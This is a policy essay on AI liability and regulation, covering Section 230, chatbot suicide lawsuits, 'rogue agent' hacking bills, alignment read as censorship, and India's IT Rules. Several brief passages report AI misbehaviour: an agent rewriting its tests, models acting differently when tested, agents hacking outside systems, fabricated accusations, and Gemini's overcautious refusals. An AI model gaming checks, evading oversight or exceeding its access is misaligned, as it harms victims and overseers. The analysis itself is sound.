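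Regret over social media is not on the list. This is evidence against the thesis, because a reader of all six hearings would probably have noticed such regret if it dominated how senators understood AI. The evidence may be weak, though, because Leach's coding concentrated on understandings that draw on visions of technological progress or on the industry's account of the public interest. Regret over social media is a belief about Congress, and at the first hearing it came mostly from the senators, so a search for ideas passing from industry to legislators could easily miss it. Leach also gives representative examples but no counts, so readers can't tell how often any theme appeared.

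Leach's statement that participants "overwhelmingly" represented the industry is too strong for her own table. She counts 21 witnesses in both the methods section and the appendix, but writes in the findings that industry representatives made up "ten of sixteen participants". In the appendix, she classes eight of the 21 as technology industry alone, three as industry combined with academia or research, and two as formerly of the industry. Industry therefore supplied well under half the witnesses on the narrowest count, and 13 of 21 if every past or partial connection is included.

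The hearing titles also suggest how much attention Blumenthal's subcommittee gave to content. Two of the six sessions dealt with journalism and election deepfakes. But the subcommittee took up loss of control as well. The second hearing's witnesses included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two computer scientists well known for warning about it, and the last hearing's witnesses included former OpenAI insiders.

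### Who provided the words?

Altman's reply to Graham left open whether a court would agree with him. Under the test judges usually apply, a defendant is immune under Section 230(c)(1) only if three conditions are met: the defendant provides or uses an interactive computer service, the claim treats the defendant as the publisher or speaker of some information, and somebody else provided that information. With chatbots, most of the difficulty is in deciding who provided the information.

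Suppose a dentist's rival posts a review falsely claiming that the dentist almost pulled the wrong tooth. When someone asks a chatbot about the dentist, it quotes the review with a link, and the dentist sues the chatbot's owner for libel. The owner would probably be immune under Section 230, as a search engine would, because it runs an online service, the libel claim treats it as a publisher, and the rival wrote the quoted words.

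If the chatbot summarises the review and reports only that a reviewer describes a near-mistake, the owner can cite *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*, which a federal appeals court decided in 2016. A Google search result had run a man's name together with a phrase about child indecency from an unrelated case, which appeared next to his in a legal publication. The court held Google immune because it had only trimmed and displayed other people's text. But if the chatbot drops the word "almost" and tells the user that the dentist pulled the wrong tooth, the summary contains a claim that the rival never made.

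Courts handle such mixtures with a test called material contribution. It comes from a 2008 appeals court decision about Roommates.com, a website for finding housemates. The site made users state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and matched them on the answers, allegedly in breach of housing discrimination law. The court held that a service helps to develop content, and so loses its immunity, if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality". The compulsory questions met this test, but a blank box for additional comments did not, even when users typed discriminatory things into it. Under this test, the chatbot's owner would stay protected if the chatbot corrected the review's spelling, but probably not if it dropped "almost", because the omission makes the accusation much worse.

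Finally, the chatbot adds that regulators once suspended the dentist's licence, a claim nobody has ever written anywhere. Marcus told the senators about a similar real case, in which a chatbot accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a *Washington Post* article that did not exist. The immunity should fail here. The owner could argue that the model learned its language from other people's writing and that the user's question prompted the answer, but the same reasoning would mean that novelists are not the authors of their novels. The dentist would still have to prove libel. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT invented an embezzlement claim against him, and in 2025 a Georgia court ruled for the company on ordinary defamation grounds.

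Justice Neil Gorsuch touched on the problem in February 2023, when the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about YouTube's recommendations of terrorist videos. He remarked that AI generates poetry and polemics, which goes beyond picking, choosing, analysing or digesting content and is not protected by Section 230. He was assuming this in order to ask about something else, so the remark has no legal force. Two days after Blumenthal's hearing, the Court decided the case without interpreting Section 230.

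The verbs Gorsuch used come from Section 230, and they also supply the best argument for immunity. The statute defines an interactive computer service to include providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", and summarising is a form of digesting. If summarising makes a company the author, search excerpts and machine translations could lose immunity too. There is also a practical argument, which goes back to Prodigy, that a company liable for every sentence users can coax out of a model will refuse many legitimate medical and legal questions, and that small developers will not be able to afford the lawyers.

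But a company that is even partly responsible for creating a statement counts as its provider. Immunity for invented accusations would also leave the dentist with nobody to sue, because there is no other author. Cox and Wyden both said in 2023 that their provision does not cover generative AI, though judges give little weight to what legislators say about a law decades after passing it. The case against immunity seems much stronger than the case for it when a chatbot invents a claim. It is weaker for quotations and close summaries, and a court could find only part of a chatbot's answer immune.

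### Bills to open the courts, and bills to close them

Four weeks after the hearing, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. It would have removed Section 230 immunity from any claim whose underlying conduct involved the use or provision of generative AI. This wording was so broad that a social network using a model to tidy up a user's libellous post might have lost its protection for the whole post. The bill created no new right to sue, and mainly took away a defence that Altman had just said he was not claiming. Hawley asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent in December 2023, but Ted Cruz of Texas objected, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

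Durbin and Hawley went further in September 2025 with the AI LEAD Act, whose full title begins "Aligning Incentives", meaning the incentives of companies. The bill would class AI systems as products and let injured people, state attorneys general and the federal government sue developers for defective design or failure to warn. Hawley had sketched roughly the same statute for Altman two years earlier, but the bill made one important change. Plaintiffs would sue over how a company built its system, and would not need to treat the company as a publisher.

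Other members of Congress wanted to protect developers. In June 2025 Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed the RISE Act, which would shield developers from civil suits over errors when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems. To qualify, developers would have to publish certain documents, including a specification of how they intend the model to behave. The shield would not cover recklessness. This is closer to India's conditional safe harbour than to Section 230. Of all these bills, it also comes closest to the definition of alignment, since outsiders could compare the model's behaviour with the published specification.

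Most American injury law is state law, so a federal statute that overrode enough of it could give AI developers something like immunity without calling it that. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. The idea returned in September 2026 in a draft Senate bill that would override state AI laws and let Washington block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported that senators were discussing a law to make companies responsible for designing safe AI products. Under the proposal, the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent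 Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026).

Lawyers call an obligation to take reasonable steps a duty of care, and Blumenthal had used the phrase in 2023 when discussing Hawley's proposal for lawsuits. A plaintiff invokes this duty after an injury, but under the 2026 version the commerce secretary could ask for proof before one occurred. As part of the bargain, the states would lose their own AI laws. McQue (2026) reported that month in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that states were pressing ahead with chatbot rules while technology companies tried to word them to exempt key products.

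### Speech or product

Families went to court before Congress acted. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in a Florida federal court in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. He had spent months chatting with a persona on Character.AI, the company's app for talking with invented characters. The company's main defence was the First Amendment, which protects speech and the public's right to receive it.

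American courts had long been reluctant to treat words as defective products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who had relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that product liability law covers a book as an object but not the ideas in it. The court distinguished aeronautical charts, which pilots use more like a compass, and suggested that software might also count as a product if it fails to do what it was designed to do. A chatbot that recommends a poisonous dose could fall on either side of that line, because it gives advice, like the encyclopedia, but is also software that has failed at its task.

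In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed. She was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She treated the app as a product where the claims arose from defects in the app, but not where they arose from ideas or expressions within it. This distinction is easier to apply to a missing age check than to a model's tendency to play along with a despairing child, which is a design fault that appears only in what the model says. Alignment failures in chatbots will usually raise the same difficulty. No higher court considered the point, because Character Technologies and Google, a co-defendant, agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families.

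Matthew and Maria Raine filed the leading case against OpenAI on 26 August 2025. Their 16-year-old son Adam had gone from using ChatGPT for homework to discussing suicidal thoughts with it in the last seven months of his life, the Daily Journal reported. The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* relies on defective design and failure to warn, each pleaded under both negligence and strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness. Legal experts told the Daily Journal that the case could depend on whether the First Amendment protects ChatGPT. One allegation resembles a complaint about a social network. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the family says OpenAI had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

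OpenAI replied that the boy's misuse of the platform had caused his death, according to Kang (2025), in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*. So the company places the case under misuse. The family's lawyers call the death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". Neither side has much reason to say that the model did something nobody intended. For the family, a company that chose the dangerous behaviour is more blameworthy than one that failed to prevent it. For OpenAI, admitting that it could not control its own model would be a poor defence to a claim of defective design. Misalignment may be what happened, and it is the account that both sets of lawyers have reason to avoid. (Later evidence on sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear, bears on this.)

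New suits have arrived faster than rulings, so Marcus seems to have been right when he warned Hawley three years ago that litigation is slow. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) dealt with a petition to coordinate *Raine* and similar cases as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. In February 2026 the court coordinated twelve of them, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In April a federal judge refused to pause a related suit while the state cases went ahead, the Daily Journal (2026) reported. Edelson PC (2026), the Raines' law firm, wrote in May that courts were still working through threshold legal questions. In August the San Francisco judge approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability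 cases* (2026). Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents families, announced three more suits in October.

The social media fight was already partly about products when chatbots reached the courts, so the word "product" in these cases does not necessarily show that the platform frame has lost its hold. Lawyers had developed the product argument against social media companies as a way around Section 230. They argued that a company isn't acting as a publisher when a claim concerns the design of its app rather than the posts on it. In 2021 a federal appeals court accepted this reasoning in a case over a Snapchat filter that displayed users' speed and allegedly encouraged teenagers to drive dangerously fast. *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025) reports that a California judge again rejected a Section 230 defense in November 2025 and sent three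 cases over young users' mental health to trial. Another judge tentatively rejected the defense for TikTok's allegedly addictive features, according to Bloomberg Law's *California's TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026).

### Rogue agents and the limits of damages

On 30 September 2026 Hawley chaired a hearing on hacking by AI models, a problem that involves no harmful posts. AI companies had disclosed that their models had hacked outside systems, including government websites. Hawley said of AI agents, "At the end of the day, they're a product," and argued that if one crashes a hospital's emergency room, its makers should be responsible (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026). He planned a bill to make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and to confirm that criminal hacking law applies to both. He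 and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced it by the following evening (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). A week later Lori Trahan, a House Democrat from Massachusetts, offered a draft CLAIM Act to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

These bills are evidence against a strong version of the platform frame. Hawley had spent years on Section 230, but he did not propose takedowns or labels when agents started breaking into computers. Senators still group AI with social media when the concern is children. In August 2026 a Senate committee advanced four proposals that dealt with addictive design features and AI chatbots together, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Hawley has also kept the same remedy,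 since he wanted people to be able to sue over misinformation in 2023 and over hacking in 2026.

Lawsuits can reveal something about how a model behaves, because plaintiffs' lawyers can demand a company's test results and internal messages. A company that expects to pay for injuries also has a reason to look for faults beforehand, which is what Blumenthal meant by forcing companies to think ahead. But courts decide who pays for an injury, and without an injury there is usually no case. The coding agent that rewrote its tests in a laboratory, for example, harmed nobody who could sue. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test gives nobody grounds to sue until it misbehaves elsewhere. When a case settles, as Garcia's did, the public may never learn why the model acted as it did. A company that has lost control of a system may also be unable to stop it, even if it can pay damages.

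The choice of legal standard matters more here than the choice between speech and product. Recklessness generally means disregarding a known risk, so under Hawley's bill a developer could benefit from not looking hard for risks. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the September hearing that hacking laws have a similar weakness. He said prosecutors may have to prove intent, a requirement legislators wrote with human offenders in mind. He recommended strict liability for developers, which would remove their incentive to avoid learning about risks and let a court award damages without determining what the agent was disposed to do.

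Another witness, Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the AI testing group Apollo Research, wanted companies to evaluate models during development and internal use, and to preserve the written reasoning that agents produce as they work. In 2023 Blumenthal had taken Altman's warning about superhuman machines to be about jobs, but by the time of Hobbhahn's testimony he was supporting another of Hawley's bills, under which the Department of Energy would test advanced systems for risks including loss of control.

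## Distrust of content moderation: alignment read as censorship in Washington

While the senators who regretted Section 230 thought Washington had asked too little of social media companies, many Republicans believed that Biden administration officials had pressed the companies to suppress lawful posts, especially about Covid-19 and elections. Anyone who believes this has reason to be suspicious when an official asks an AI company to change how its model behaves, and alignment work consists largely of changing how models behave.

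### *Murthy v. Missouri*

Missouri, Louisiana and several individuals sued the administration in 2022 over the alleged pressure. Lawyers call it jawboning when officials pressure a company informally instead of issuing a legal order. In July 2023 Terry Doughty, a federal judge in Louisiana, barred several agencies from urging platforms to remove protected speech. An appeals court narrowed his order, and in June 2024 the Supreme Court reversed it 6–3 in *Murthy v. Missouri*.

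The majority decided only that the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning they had not shown that the government was likely to cause them a future injury that the court could prevent. Renée DiResta (2026), in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do…*, recounts that the justices noted that platforms had their own reasons to moderate. The plaintiffs could therefore rarely trace a deleted post to an official. The majority also wrote that many of Doughty's factual findings "appear to be clearly erroneous". It did not decide whether officials had violated the First Amendment, though the three dissenters thought the evidence suggested that they had.

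President Trump adopted the plaintiffs' account on his first day back in office, in an order stating that the previous administration had "trampled free speech rights". Two of the plaintiffs then withdrew because they had joined the government. One of them, Jay Bhattacharya, became director of the National Institutes of Health, a defendant in the case.

The remaining parties settled in March 2026 on terms recorded in a *Consent Decree* from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana. For ten years, the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) may not threaten five social media platforms with punishment to make them suppress the plaintiffs' protected posts. The agencies may still give the platforms information and say publicly that a post is wrong. The decree doesn't protect anyone else's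 posts, and it doesn't mention AI companies.

DiResta argues that both sides wanted this outcome by 2026, so the settlement is poor evidence of what Biden's officials did. She has a stake, having worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that Doughty had forbidden the agencies to work with. But the decree supports her argument, since the parties agreed that nobody should read it as an admission. Missouri's attorney general nevertheless announced that it acknowledged censorship by the Biden administration, including censorship of material about the 2020 election, which took place before Biden was president. When the Justice Department (2026) settled a related suit in May, one of its senior lawyers described government-encouraged censorship on social media as an established fact. The executive branch had adopted this belief as its position, although the courts had not confirmed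 it.

### *Censorship's Next Frontier*

AI entered this dispute as a tool for moderating posts. In February 2024 a House subcommittee on the "weaponization" of the federal government reported on National Science Foundation grants to universities and non-profit groups. Representative Harriet Hageman, who served on the subcommittee, recalls in *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI* that it accused the foundation of paying for AI tools to censor online speech "at scale". In December 2024 the House Judiciary Committee's Republican staff accused officials, in *Censorship's Next Frontier*, of trying to censor the AI models themselves.

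The staff began with social media and then turned to AI. They put "safety" and "alignment" in quotation marks and presented the US AI Safety Institute's testing of unreleased models as a way to control speech. The institute, an office of the Commerce Department, had signed voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 that gave it early access to their models.

Critics of content moderation had long put "misinformation" in quotation marks in the same way, implying that an official had attached a scientific-sounding label to an opinion he disliked. This can be a fair criticism of "misinformation", because somebody has to judge whether a statement is false and people disagree about the judgement. It is a weaker criticism of "alignment", because the engineer whose coding agent rewrote the tests could look at the files and see that it had disobeyed.

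The Biden administration had made the two subjects easier to confuse by covering both in the same documents. Its main AI measures divide roughly as follows.

| Measure | Bias, discrimination and false content | Dangerous capabilities and loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, October 2022 (not binding) | Protection against discrimination by algorithms | A general call to test systems before use |
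| Voluntary commitments by AI companies, from July 2023 | Research on harmful bias; marks on AI-made audio and images | Tests for help with biological weapons and hacking, and for a model's ability to copy itself |
| Executive order on AI, October 2023 | Guidance on discrimination in areas such as housing; work on labelling synthetic content | Reports to the government on the most powerful models, including the results of safety tests |
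| AI Safety Institute agreements, August 2024 | Nothing in the test results published that year | Tests of skill in biology, hacking and software development |

The 2023 order listed the ability to evade human control through deception among the dangers of powerful models, which is close to the definition of loss of control. It also covered discrimination by landlords' screening software. In July 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that housed the AI Safety Institute, published a list of twelve risks from generative AI. The list included information about chemical and biological weapons, harmful bias and "information integrity", so the connection Jordan's staff drew between safety and speech had a basis in the government's own documents.

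In the staff's account, officials had pressed platforms over lawful speech and justified this as protecting the public. Now officials were asking AI companies for commitments about bias and for early access to models. The staff's argument depends on the inference that the early access was also about speech, but the institute's own tests are evidence against this. On 18 December 2024, the day the House report came out, the institute published its results for OpenAI's o1 model, which covered hacking, biology and programming.

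A Senate Commerce Committee document about CISA makes a better argument. Congress created CISA with bipartisan support to protect national security, but the document says it became an "unaccountable censorship agency" and warns legislators to remember this when considering new AI agencies. On this argument, it hardly matters that an AI institute tests for weapons knowledge today, because its successors could use the same access and relationships to ask for something else. The danger is real, but it seems a better reason to set a narrow legal mandate than to have no tests.

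The Judiciary staff did not speak for the whole House, either. One day earlier, a bipartisan task force led by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, had published a 253-page report on AI. Iyer and Hendrix (2024), in *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report*, counted 89 recommendations in 15 chapters. The task force gave Republicans who wanted to consider AI without starting from social media a place to do so.

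### Letters to sixteen companies, and a subpoena to OpenAI

Jim Jordan of Ohio, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to sixteen AI companies on 13 March 2025. The committee's index, *Letters*, lists the letters as requests for information and uses "subpoena" only for other items, although Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration* called them subpoenas. Jordan asked for five years of documents on the "moderation, deletion, suppression, restriction, or reduced circulation" of an AI model's inputs or outputs. He was interested in the Biden administration's efforts against "harmful bias" and "algorithmic discrimination".

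Engadget found it odd that Jordan had written to Adobe and Nvidia, which don't run speech platforms. They were included because he wrote to exactly the sixteen companies that had signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments. Jordan was treating the commitments as the AI equivalent of the emails between officials and Facebook, even though the companies had also promised in them to test whether their models could help make biological weapons or copy themselves.

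His wording also came from social media. A post has "reduced circulation" when a platform ranks it lower, but the phrase has no clear meaning for a training dataset. Read literally, the request would cover any discussion with officials about why a model refuses to explain how to make nerve gas, because a refusal restricts the model's output. A developer's lawyer would probably advise staff to be careful about having such discussions.

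In his second inquiry, Jordan subpoenaed eight companies in February 2025, including Meta, TikTok and X, for their communications with foreign governments about what *Chairman Jordan Subpoenas Big Tech for Information on Foreign Censorship* (House Judiciary Committee, 2025) called censorship laws. He added OpenAI on 5 November. According to MLex's *US House Judiciary Chair Jordan subpoenas OpenAI's communications to foreign governments* (2025), his letter to Sam Altman treated ChatGPT as a "very large online platform" under the Digital Services Act. Jordan applied this category to ChatGPT before the European Commission had done so, in order to object to the consequences.

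The reasoning behind the subpoena is stronger than that slip suggests. Bloomberg Law's *Key House Republican Presses OpenAI's CEO Over Foreign Rules* (2025) reports Jordan's concern that measures in the EU, the UK and Brazil could limit what Americans can say on AI and other online platforms, since companies tend to apply one policy worldwide. AI models may be more exposed to this than social networks. A platform can hide a post in France and leave it up in Ohio, but training a model to avoid a subject changes it for everybody, unless the developer keeps separate versions or instead uses a filter it can switch off by country.

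The inquiry continued in 2026. The House Judiciary Committee's *New Report Exposes European Commission Decade-Long Campaign to Censor American Speech* (2026) summarises a February report by the committee's staff, who counted more than 100 closed-door meetings since 2020 in which, they wrote, the European Commission pressed platforms about moderation. In March, after reports that Commission staff had moved to self-deleting encrypted messages, Jordan reminded ten companies that their subpoenas were still in force. The companies listed in the committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026) now included OpenAI and xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, as well as Reddit, Rumble and TikTok.

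### The institute loses the word "safety"

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gives as his reason that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Trump's January order on social media had accused the previous administration of infringing free speech "under the guise of combatting 'misinformation'", though the phrase is common and the echo may be a coincidence. The institute's published tests had measured whether models could help with hacking and biology. Nothing in those tests explains why Lutnick brought up censorship, but the House report of six months earlier does.

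FedScoop judged that the renamed centre's main role was more or less the same. Lutnick's department told it to make voluntary agreements with developers and to test their models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also told the centre to look for backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior" in the AI systems of America's adversaries. Looking for covert behaviour requires much the same methods whether the model is Chinese or American, so the centre would keep some of the skills that alignment testing requires. However, the department's statement does not mention loss of control.

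Paulo Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, explains the new name as a choice between reducing long-term risks and putting innovation, speed and competition with other countries first, and doesn't mention censorship. The name itself supports his explanation, as does Lutnick's pairing of censorship with "regulations". Britain had also replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name four months earlier, without having had a dispute like *Murthy*. The censorship complaint probably helped make the old name indefensible among Republicans, but the wish to compete with China would have been reason enough to change it.

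Seven weeks later, the administration showed in its AI Action Plan that it could separate the two subjects. It told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from the agency's guidance on AI risk, but also called for research into controlling AI systems and into interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

### Gemini's pictures and the order on "woke AI"

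The administration's best example of a model with built-in politics was Google's Gemini. In February 2024, users who asked it for pictures of German soldiers in 1943 got racially diverse Nazis, and other users got American founding fathers of several races. Gemini also refused some requests for pictures of white people. Google stopped it from generating images of people within weeks of launching the feature.

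Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained that the company had tuned the model to show a range of people, so that a request such as a picture of a footballer would not always produce the same sort of person. The tuning did not account for requests where a range made no sense. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended, and treated harmless requests as sensitive.

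Two complaints about Gemini are easy to confuse. Some critics objected to the aim of showing a range of people, a value that Google had chosen and most users could not see. The other complaint was about the pictures of the founding fathers, which failed to carry out that aim, because Google wanted variety in pictures of footballers, not historical figures. This failure was misalignment by the definition used here. Better alignment methods would have prevented it, but would not have satisfied anyone who disliked the aim. Raghavan attributed the problem to Google's own tuning and mentioned no request from an official, so the episode is good evidence that developers build values into models but no evidence that the government told them to.

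On 23 July 2025 Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Its opening cites a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, an obvious reference to Gemini. The order sets two principles for large language models that federal agencies buy. Models should be truthful when people ask for facts or analysis, and should make uncertainty clear. They should also be ideologically neutral, and developers should not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into their answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order also called for guidance that would give vendors latitude in how they comply.

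That guidance, the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), followed on 11 December. Every agency buying a language model must ask the vendor for four things: a policy on acceptable use, a summary of the model's training, risks and test results, instructions for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. An agency that wants more assurance can also ask about:

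- the standing instructions that the developer gives the model;
- the kinds of output that its moderation and safety filters block;
- the results of bias tests, for example on pairs of political prompts;
- any training that took place outside the United States;
- any changes made to comply with a foreign government's rules.

The last item brings the subject of Jordan's inquiry, foreign censorship, into procurement. A vendor that adjusted its model for the Digital Services Act might have to disclose that. Under the guidance, agencies should write the requirements into their contracts so that they can terminate one if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies. The guidance does not apply to national security systems, though it encourages agencies to follow it there too. It expires after two years unless the budget director extends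 it.

Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) observed that the word "woke" appears in the guidance only in the title of Trump's order, and that the rest reads like the government's usual approach to high-risk contracts. It also noted that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had described the order as mainly aimed at DEI. That is a reason not to attribute the order entirely to fights over social media. Republicans were also fighting DEI in universities and companies, and Trump could have issued the order even without the dispute over content moderation in *Murthy*.

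The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 is another case where the political language did not match the substance. The two sides disagreed over contract terms, because Anthropic would not let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. When Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, he called it a "radical left, woke company". The complaint about ideology was thus part of the argument, but the disputed limits concerned what the customer could do with a model, not whether the model gave neutral answers.

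### Where the comparison with censorship holds

The view of alignment as censorship is right in several respects. Developers choose a model's values, and, as Appel observed, users notice the results less often than they notice a deleted post. A few companies make these choices for hundreds of millions of people. Those companies also want government contracts and fear regulation, so an official's request may carry an unstated threat. In May 2024, in a case about the National Rifle Association, a unanimous Supreme Court confirmed that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech on the government's behalf, a rule that is no less important for AI.

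How much this distrust matters to alignment depends on what an official asks for. A request to make a model's answers about immigration less offensive is very close to what the *Murthy* plaintiffs complained of. A test for weapons knowledge is different because the model's politics do not affect the score. An evaluator might, for example, give the model a laboratory procedure with a mistake in it and record whether the model finds the mistake. The test can still raise a speech question, because the developer may respond to a high score by training the model to refuse, and some of the refused questions will come from students and scientists asking for information that is lawful to publish. Someone who cares about free expression can reasonably want to know how many of these lawful requests are refused.

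Training an AI agent not to disobey instructions doesn't raise the question of censorship. To test for disobedience, an evaluator puts an agent in a closed computer system, forbids it to change a certain file, and checks the file afterwards. If the developer then trains the agent to leave such files alone, users can still say and read everything they could before. Jordan's staff put "alignment" in quotation marks as if all of it restricted speech.

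The order on woke AI is open to the same objection its supporters raised against the Biden administration. The *Murthy* decree defines punishment to include an "economic government sanction", and the guidance lets an agency end a contract because a vendor will not change its model's output. The government has a good but incomplete answer, which is that it may decide what it buys and a company remains free to sell a different model to everyone else. The guidance makes this easier by recognising that a vendor can add instructions and filters to a base model for one customer. But building one model is cheaper than building two, and a vendor that retrains its model to keep a federal contract may give all its users the result. The government would then have influenced what private citizens read, which was the original complaint about Facebook.

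The order also depends on the kind of work the House staff distrusted. To test whether a model is neutral, a tester might ask it for the best case for a gun control law and the best case against, then compare the two answers for length, quality and warnings. The tester repeats this on many subjects to estimate how the model tends to behave, which is how people test alignment. The guidance even uses the word "alignment" for the relation between models and the order's principles, and does not put it in quotation marks.

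Trump's officials kept the weapons tests in 2025 and, under a voluntary framework that Trump ordered in June 2026, sought access to the strongest models before release, which suggests that they don't object to testing itself. The Senate document's warning about CISA applies to that access as much as it did to access under Biden. An official who wants a model to give more positive answers about the president could ask for this at the same meeting where the biology results are discussed, and a company waiting for a favourable decision from Washington might find it hard to refuse.

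## Conditional immunity: India's IT Rules applied to AI models

In February 2024, the same month that Google's Gemini generated images of racially diverse Nazis, a user asked it whether Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, was a fascist. Gemini replied that some experts had characterised his policies as fascist, and mentioned his party's Hindu nationalism and its treatment of dissent. Screenshots on X showed more guarded answers to the same question about Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky. An Indian minister complained publicly about the answer on Modi and cited the rule he thought it broke, whereas an American official who wanted a chatbot to be kinder to the president would probably ask in private.

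Within hours, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a junior minister at the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), wrote on X that these were "direct violations" of Rule 3(1)(b) of the IT Rules and also broke several provisions of the criminal code. Google said it had worked quickly to address the issue and that Gemini might not always be reliable on political topics. Chandrasekhar answered that unreliability did not exempt a company from the law.

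Rule 3(1)(b) lists material that an intermediary must make reasonable efforts to keep its users from posting, such as obscene images, impersonation and deliberate misinformation. Chandrasekhar did not say which item he meant. The user had supplied only a question, and some experts had described Modi's policies that way. The complaint that the model answered differently about Trump and Zelensky was stronger, because a model that applies different standards to different leaders has a bias that its developer may not have intended. A tester could measure that bias by asking the same question about fifty heads of government. But Rule 3(1)(b) does not cover inconsistency, because the ministry wrote it for individual posts.

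On 12 March Google announced that it was restricting the election questions Gemini would answer in India, where voting began in April. The minister's complaint may have hastened the restrictions, but it can't fully explain them, because Google had announced similar ones for the American elections the previous December.

### The two advisories of March 2024

On 1 March the ministry sent platforms an advisory explaining how it expected them to meet their duties under the IT Rules. Companies would need the government's explicit permission to offer Indian users an "under-testing" or unreliable AI model, and would have to label the model's output as possibly wrong. The ministry gave them 15 days to report on what they had done.

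Aravind Srinivas, the chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called the advisory a "bad move by India". Three days after it was issued, Chandrasekhar wrote that it was aimed at large platforms and did not apply to start-ups, although the text made no such exception. He also described the permission process as insurance for companies against lawsuits from their customers. The IT Act gives the ministry no power to license AI models, so the advisory depended on companies' fear of losing their safe harbour.

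The ministry replaced the advisory on 15 March. It dropped the permission requirement and the 15-day report, but kept the rest:

- companies should not let people use AI models to share material that Rule 3(1)(b) forbids;
- their systems should not permit bias or discrimination, or threaten the electoral process;
- they should label unreliable models, and could use a pop-up to warn users;
- they should label or mark synthetic text, audio and video that could serve as misinformation or a deepfake.

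For two weeks, India had something close to a licensing rule for AI models. No other part of either advisory would have let an official stop a model before the public used it. Yet the ministry had not defined "under-testing", named the tests a model should pass or said who would judge the results, so approval would have been little evidence of how a model behaved. A company could also have kept running an unapproved model on its own servers. Of the duties that survived, the one on bias comes closest to alignment, because establishing bias takes more than one answer.

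### Is a chatbot an intermediary?

Both advisories were based on the assumption that the company behind a chatbot is an intermediary. Chambers' *Investing in AI in India*, a law-firm note on the advisories, explains that the IT Act's broad definition of the term covers anyone who receives, stores or transmits electronic records on another's behalf, or who provides any service with respect to those records. A user's request to a chatbot is an electronic record, and answering it is arguably a service with respect to that record. On this reading, the company is an intermediary and must follow the IT Rules.

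Section 79 protects an intermediary from liability only for other people's material, but a chatbot selects every word of its answer. A developer could therefore have an intermediary's duties without the protection that normally comes with them.

This creates a problem for the government as well as for developers. Under Rule 7 of the IT Rules, a company that neglects these duties loses that protection, but the ministry cannot take away protection that a developer never had for its model's answers. The developer may already be liable for defamation or a crime, but a prosecutor would have to prove the offence, and Gemini's sentence about Modi would not have been an easy case. The threat works better on Google and X than on a company that offers only a chatbot. Google and X also need immunity for the enormous number of posts they carry, and neither can be sure that a court would limit the loss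 to the chatbot.

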